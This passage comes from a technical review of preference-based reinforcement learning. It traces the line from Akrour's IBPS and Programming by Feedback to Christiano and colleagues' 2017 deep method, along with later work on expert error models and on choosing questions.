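Akrour and colleagues blamed the limited set of sample weight vectors, which the robot did not replace during training. After several answers, a few of the samples had most of the importance weight. In the workshop paper, the robot used 10,000 samples and drew a new set by MCMC whenever the effective number of samples fell below 2,000.

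Another problem may have come from the expert's rule, which was to prefer the trajectory that reached the goal first or, if neither did, the one that came closest. During the first 15 comparisons, the robot mostly stayed near the start. It then ventured further and concentrated on the correct corner, but after about 30 comparisons it spread out over the grid again. The researchers suspected that this happened because the rule gave no credit for staying at the goal. They concluded that an expert must be able to distinguish good from very good behaviour, as well as bad from very bad.

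The later grid world corrected this too, because its expert valued every time step spent at or near the goal. Since both the samples and the expert changed, any improvement can't be attributed to MCMC alone. The earlier rule was a harder test of IBPS in one respect, because it violated the method's assumption that the expert's preferences fit the robot's model of utility. That model is a weighted sum of the time spent in each cell, which can't exactly express how close a trajectory came to the goal, because that depends on a single moment.

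### Humanoids, poles and bicycles

*Programming by Feedback* (2014) kept the error model and the selection rule, and applied them to more varied problems. In its version of the grid world, the robot had to estimate the effects of its actions from 1,000 random transitions, each a record of a state, an action and the next state. It reached the target behaviour in about 30 comparisons. Akrour and colleagues considered this slow for a grid of 25 cells and attributed it to the way the robot described its trajectories. It recorded the time spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours, so when it learned that one cell was good, it learned nothing about the cells next to it.

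The paper's other tests gave these averages:

| Task | Runs | How the robot predicted the effects of actions | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao, 13 states | 5 | Model from 1,000 transitions | 10 |
| Nao, 20 states | 5 | Model from 1,000 transitions | 24 |
| Cartpole | 48 | Model from 33,000 transitions | 2 |
| Bicycle | 21 | Simulator | 15 |

Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, had to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, with three possible actions and demonstrations of ten steps. The version with 20 states needed more than twice as many comparisons as the version with 13, but its target was also farther away. The shortest route took ten actions instead of five, so the robot had to get every action right to reach the target at all. Sebag and colleagues later gave slightly higher figures, of 12 comparisons for 13 states and 25 for 20. Even then the training took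 minutes, and the experiment is the group's best evidence that the approach works on a physical robot other than the e-puck.

In cartpole, a simulated cart must move to keep its attached pole upright. The program playing the expert preferred the demonstration that lasted longer, but made random errors. The robot described each trajectory by nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near one combination of angle and speed. Two comparisons were enough on average, whatever the values of M_E and M_A. Two answers can distinguish only four possibilities, so the task provides little evidence about learning complicated preferences. Once the feature nearest to the balanced position had the highest weight, the robot only had to work out how to control the cart, and it already had a model of the cart built from 33,000 transitions.

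The bicycle was a harder control problem than cartpole. A neural network with 210 adjustable weights had to steer and shift the rider's position for up to 30,000 time steps. Most controllers either fell within 300 steps or stayed upright to the end. Least-squares policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had worked for cartpole, did not find a decent controller using the learned utility. The researchers replaced it with CMA-ES, which tried different network weights in the simulator, but they still represented the expert's preferences as a weighted sum of features.

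With M_E = M_A = 1, the robot needed about 15 comparisons. The paper calls this a low-noise setting and says that the results "gracefully degrade" with more noise, but the plot shows only this setting. In the grid world, this value was the highest noise level. The noise bound is in units of utility, so the same number can mean little noise on one task and a lot on another.

Akrour and colleagues compare their results on both simulated tasks with those of Wilson's group, whose method needed about 15 comparisons on cartpole and 20 on the bicycle. They attribute their advantage on the bicycle to learning weights for a trajectory's features, which involved a fifth as many parameters as learning the policy directly. The result is more impressive because their bicycle had continuous controls, while Wilson's had only five possible actions.

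However, the number of comparisons is a poor measure of the expert's work here. Wilson and colleagues used clips of ten time steps in most of their tasks. If their cartpole clips were the same length, the expert watched 300 time steps to make 15 comparisons. A single successful cartpole demonstration in *Programming by Feedback* lasted 3,000 time steps.

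## From IBPS to deep preference-based reinforcement learning

### What the 2017 paper cites

Four years after IBPS, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*. The algorithm learns a reward from comparisons, trains a policy on that reward and then collects comparisons of the policy's new behaviour.

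Christiano and colleagues also cite PPL, but not "Interactive Robot Education", although they do cite Wirth and Fürnkranz's survey from the same workshop. The documented influence therefore comes from the French group's other papers. *Programming by Feedback* had kept the error model and selection rule of IBPS, so Christiano and colleagues could have learned of both from that paper, but they adopted neither. They followed Wilson's group in asking about short clips.

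*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) also describes the 2017 method as an extension of earlier preference-based methods, and names *Programming by Feedback* as one of them. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) cites the workshop paper itself, but Akrour co-wrote both.

### A neural network in place of a weighted sum

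One weight per feature suits a camera image reduced to 16 states, but not a whole Atari screen. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weights with a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation and action. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, with R₁ and R₂ as the total rewards of the two clips:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Training adjusts the network to make the expert's answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains another network, the policy, to maximise the predicted reward.

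| | IBPS | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One weight per given feature | Neural network |
| What the expert compares | A whole trajectory with the best so far | Two clips of 1–2 seconds |
| Comparisons | 5 on the e-puck, up to 60 in the grid world | 700 on simulated robots, 5,500 on Atari games |
| Choice of question | High EUS | Disagreement among three reward networks |
| Chance of a mistake | Falls to zero at the noise bound M | Never falls below 5% |

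A neural network can generalise between similar situations, whereas the grid-world robot learned nothing about a cell from its neighbours. But the utility of a clip is still a sum over time steps, so the network, like IBPS, has difficulty with goals that depend on a single moment.

The experts were mostly contractors who did not know the algorithm. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and a run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Even a very short clip took people a while to understand, so making clips shorter eventually stopped saving time.

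The clips generally began in different states, so one could look better just because it started from a better position. Christiano and colleagues had used such comparisons successfully, although Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that they knew of no algorithm that could handle them. According to Akrour's 2024 talk, the contractors had instructions to judge the actions in a clip, not the situation.

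On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 answers. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as those of a program that knew this reward to equally efficient, depending on the task. On seven Atari games the results were mixed. With human answers the method never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, it beat a standard algorithm that had the true reward, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 of their own comparisons. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between people and the program mean little.

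Like PPL and its successors, the method keeps questioning the expert during training, so the expert sees what the agent does with the reward it has learned so far. One test supports the need for this. When the researchers asked all their questions at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

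### Choosing questions when training is slow

To choose each demonstration, IBPS solves many reinforcement learning problems, which is quick with 16 states and a known model. A deep reinforcement learning problem can take hours or days, as Akrour points out, so a person would wait far too long between questions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore chose clips from what the policy had already done. They trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed the expert the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They call this selection method "a crude approximation", and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. They write that the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of the information, and cite APRIL for this idea.

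In his talk, Akrour calls these choices "concessions" that made the approach work with deep networks. He asks whether the stored clips are diverse enough, whether three networks capture the uncertainty, and whether choosing by disagreement explores too much. For example, the networks may disagree about which of two poor behaviours is worse, even though the answer would not change the best policy. Such a question has a low EUS, because whichever trajectory the expert chose would be poor.

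Deep methods need 500 or more answers, which Akrour considers unrealistic for one person. Wirth and colleagues found that 5 to 40 were typical on simpler problems, although much of this difference comes from the tasks. In the 2017 study, several contractors could share the work, but then the reward no longer reflects one person's preferences. This matters for Akrour's current project, which aims to learn how individual farmers want to trade off goals when watering and fertilising crops. He suggests going back to actively searching for questions, supported by faster and more reliable reinforcement learning. Outside robotics, the main use of human comparisons is now to train language models.

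### A clear difference misjudged

The 2017 method does not simply replace an error rate that depends on the margin with a constant one. It combines them. The model assumes a 10% chance that the expert answers at random, and otherwise uses the Bradley-Terry probability:

P = 0.9/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))) + 0.05.

Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people sometimes make errors however large the difference is. Suppose the correct reward function scores clip 1 higher by 10, and a distracted expert chooses clip 2. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives this answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so fitting it could distort the reward badly. With the constant, the probability is 1 in 20. IBPS has no such protection against mistakes when the difference exceeds M. The expert's mistake on the e-puck looks more like a lapse of attention than a difficult judgement.

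The constant makes clear answers less informative. If every answer has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits instead of 1. Five answers could then distinguish about 12 alternatives instead of 32. This loss matters little with 700 comparisons but more with five. The 10%, like M, is an assumption that the algorithm does not adjust to the expert.

Unlike IBPS, the 2017 model can learn how consistent the expert's answers are. If the answers to close comparisons are inconsistent, the network can fit them better by shrinking all its reward differences, which makes its predictions less certain. IBPS cannot do this because it fixes both M and the length of the weight vector.

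In their survey, Wirth and colleagues compare the main error models. They call the IBPS model "integrated piecewise", while *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) calls it a "ridge noise model". The table adds the 10% rule, which the survey leaves out of its entry for the 2017 method. N is the number of comparisons so far.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at a tiny margin | At a very large margin |
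|---|---|---|
| No mistakes (0/1) | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | About 1/2 | Near 0 |
| Sigmoid (Bradley-Terry) | About 1/2 | Near 0 |
| Ridge (IBPS) | About 1/2 | Exactly 0 from M onwards |
| Combined 0/1 and sigmoid | About 1/(2N) | Near 0 |
| Sigmoid with 10% random answers | About 1/2 | 1/20 |

The ranking-SVM of PPL and APRIL does not assign probabilities to answers. Its penalty for contradicting an answer keeps growing with the margin, so a mistaken answer about a large difference has the most influence. Of the models in the table, only the one with random answers gives such a mistake a substantial probability.

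### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Deep methods were sensitive to errors. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark, B-Pref (2021), in which a simulated expert can answer somewhat randomly, give too much weight to the end of a clip, skip questions or reverse its answer by accident. Two leading deep methods, including the one from 2017, performed well only when the expert made no errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these types of error to experts who judge one clip at a time.

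Several newer methods try to find and remove wrong answers. One of them, RIME, distrusts answers that differ strongly from the reward network's prediction, and reverses some of them. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks. They reversed between 10% and 40% of a program's answers, either at random or according to a pattern. One pattern affected the pairs to which the reward network gave the most similar totals, and another affected pairs of trajectories that were physically similar. These are some of RIME's average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

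| Task and share of wrong answers | Random | Similar predicted reward | Similar trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 918 | 777 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 498 | 517 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 | 550 | 585 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 | 182 | 381 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 460 | 443 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 195 | 214 |

Patterned mistakes did more damage on HalfCheetah and Quadruped in these tests, but not consistently on Walker. Scores often varied by more than 100 points between runs. RIME has difficulty with pairs whose predicted rewards are similar, because neither answer contradicts a prediction near 50%. Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not filter answers. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah tests, 37% of the Walker tests and 44% of the Quadruped tests, while an equal share among the four methods would be 25%.

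The mistakes on pairs with similar predicted rewards resemble those in IBPS but are more severe. Li and colleagues reversed every answer when the difference in predicted reward was below a threshold, whereas the IBPS expert is right at least half the time even on the closest pairs. They also measured closeness with the robot's current reward network instead of the expert's true utility.

Another of their tests fits the reasoning behind IBPS better. A small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, acted as the expert in cartpole and gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. The robot still learned, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were equally frequent but random. Most of the model's mistakes were between similar images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much a robot can learn from an expert.

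*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people contradicted the task's official reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The paper treats these answers as noise. But random choices would contradict the reward only half the time, so at 60% people may have been judging something else. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, in some comparisons, most preferred the clip with the lower official reward, even though the totals were on the screen, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Correcting such answers to match the reward would discard the preferences the robot was supposed to learn.

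*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates carelessness from imperfect knowledge. As in IBPS, the expert compares whole trajectories, and utility is a weighted sum of known features. But the expert judges by a weight vector ϑ that differs from the true vector θ. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in utility under ϑ multiplied by a parameter β, which is higher when the expert answers more deliberately. Another parameter, λ, represents the expert's knowledge. Each entry of ϑ deviates from the corresponding entry of θ by a random amount with standard deviation 1/λ. Because ϑ stays the same across comparisons, the expert can repeat the same kind of mistake, whereas errors in IBPS are independent. More answers from this expert would reveal ϑ more precisely, but not how it differs from θ.

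Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm starts from a set of existing comparisons. It then repeatedly draws two weight vectors from its posterior, finds the best policy for each and asks the expert to compare the results. They proved a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. The shortfall was smaller when the algorithm had information about the expert's competence. Akrour and colleagues had also wanted IBPS to model competence, but this algorithm is given that information rather than learning it from the expert's answers.

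### Questions that are easier to answer

The grid world experiments had shown that an overcautious robot asks about closer pairs and so receives more wrong answers. Later researchers made a question's difficulty part of the selection rule. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, objected that existing methods chose questions whose answers the robot could not predict, without considering whether a person could answer them. In the extreme case of two identical trajectories, the expert has to guess, and that is the only reason the robot cannot predict the answer.

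Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*, the amount that the answer is expected to reveal about w:

information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)].

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew w. For identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Suppose instead that half of the plausible weight vectors favour one trajectory and half the other, each with 95% reliability. The first term is still 1 bit, but the second falls to 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In simulations and a user study, this rule produced easier questions and faster learning. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for such methods, add that learning can improve further if people may answer "about equal". Akrour's group had already offered that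 option on the e-puck.

EUS already contains a preference for easy questions. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so without noise

EUS(u, u′) = ½[EU(u) + EU(u′)] + ½E|z|,

where E|z| is the expected size of the margin. Of two pairs with the same average utility, IBPS prefers the one with the larger expected margin, which the expert is more likely to judge correctly. This did not prevent the problem in the grid world, because the expectation is an average over the robot's posterior. While the posterior is vague, a pair can differ greatly under many plausible weight vectors and hardly at all under the true one.

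*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain in a method that otherwise looks much like IBPS. It keeps a posterior over the weights of a linear reward, draws varied weight vectors from it, computes a good trajectory for each and shows the user the most informative pair. It can also change the simulated surroundings, for example by replacing grass with gravel, to reveal differences that the original setting would hide. Participants in a user study reported less mental effort than with earlier methods. A posterior over linear weights is a standard starting point, so the similarity to IBPS is not evidence of influence.

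In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) learn from people which questions are too hard. They note that an expert may be unable to choose between two equally good or two equally bad trajectories, much as Sebag had observed in 2013. When the expert cannot tell which of two behaviours is better, a second network uses that response to learn which pairs people can judge. The robot favours such pairs in its questions. Its reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the expert's preferences and 0.6 to behaving in ways that are easy to distinguish from its earlier policies. After each round of questions it trains a new policy from scratch, because small changes to an old one tend to produce similar behaviour. In tests with four-legged robots, *DAPPER* was the only method that kept learning reliably as the comparisons became harder to judge.
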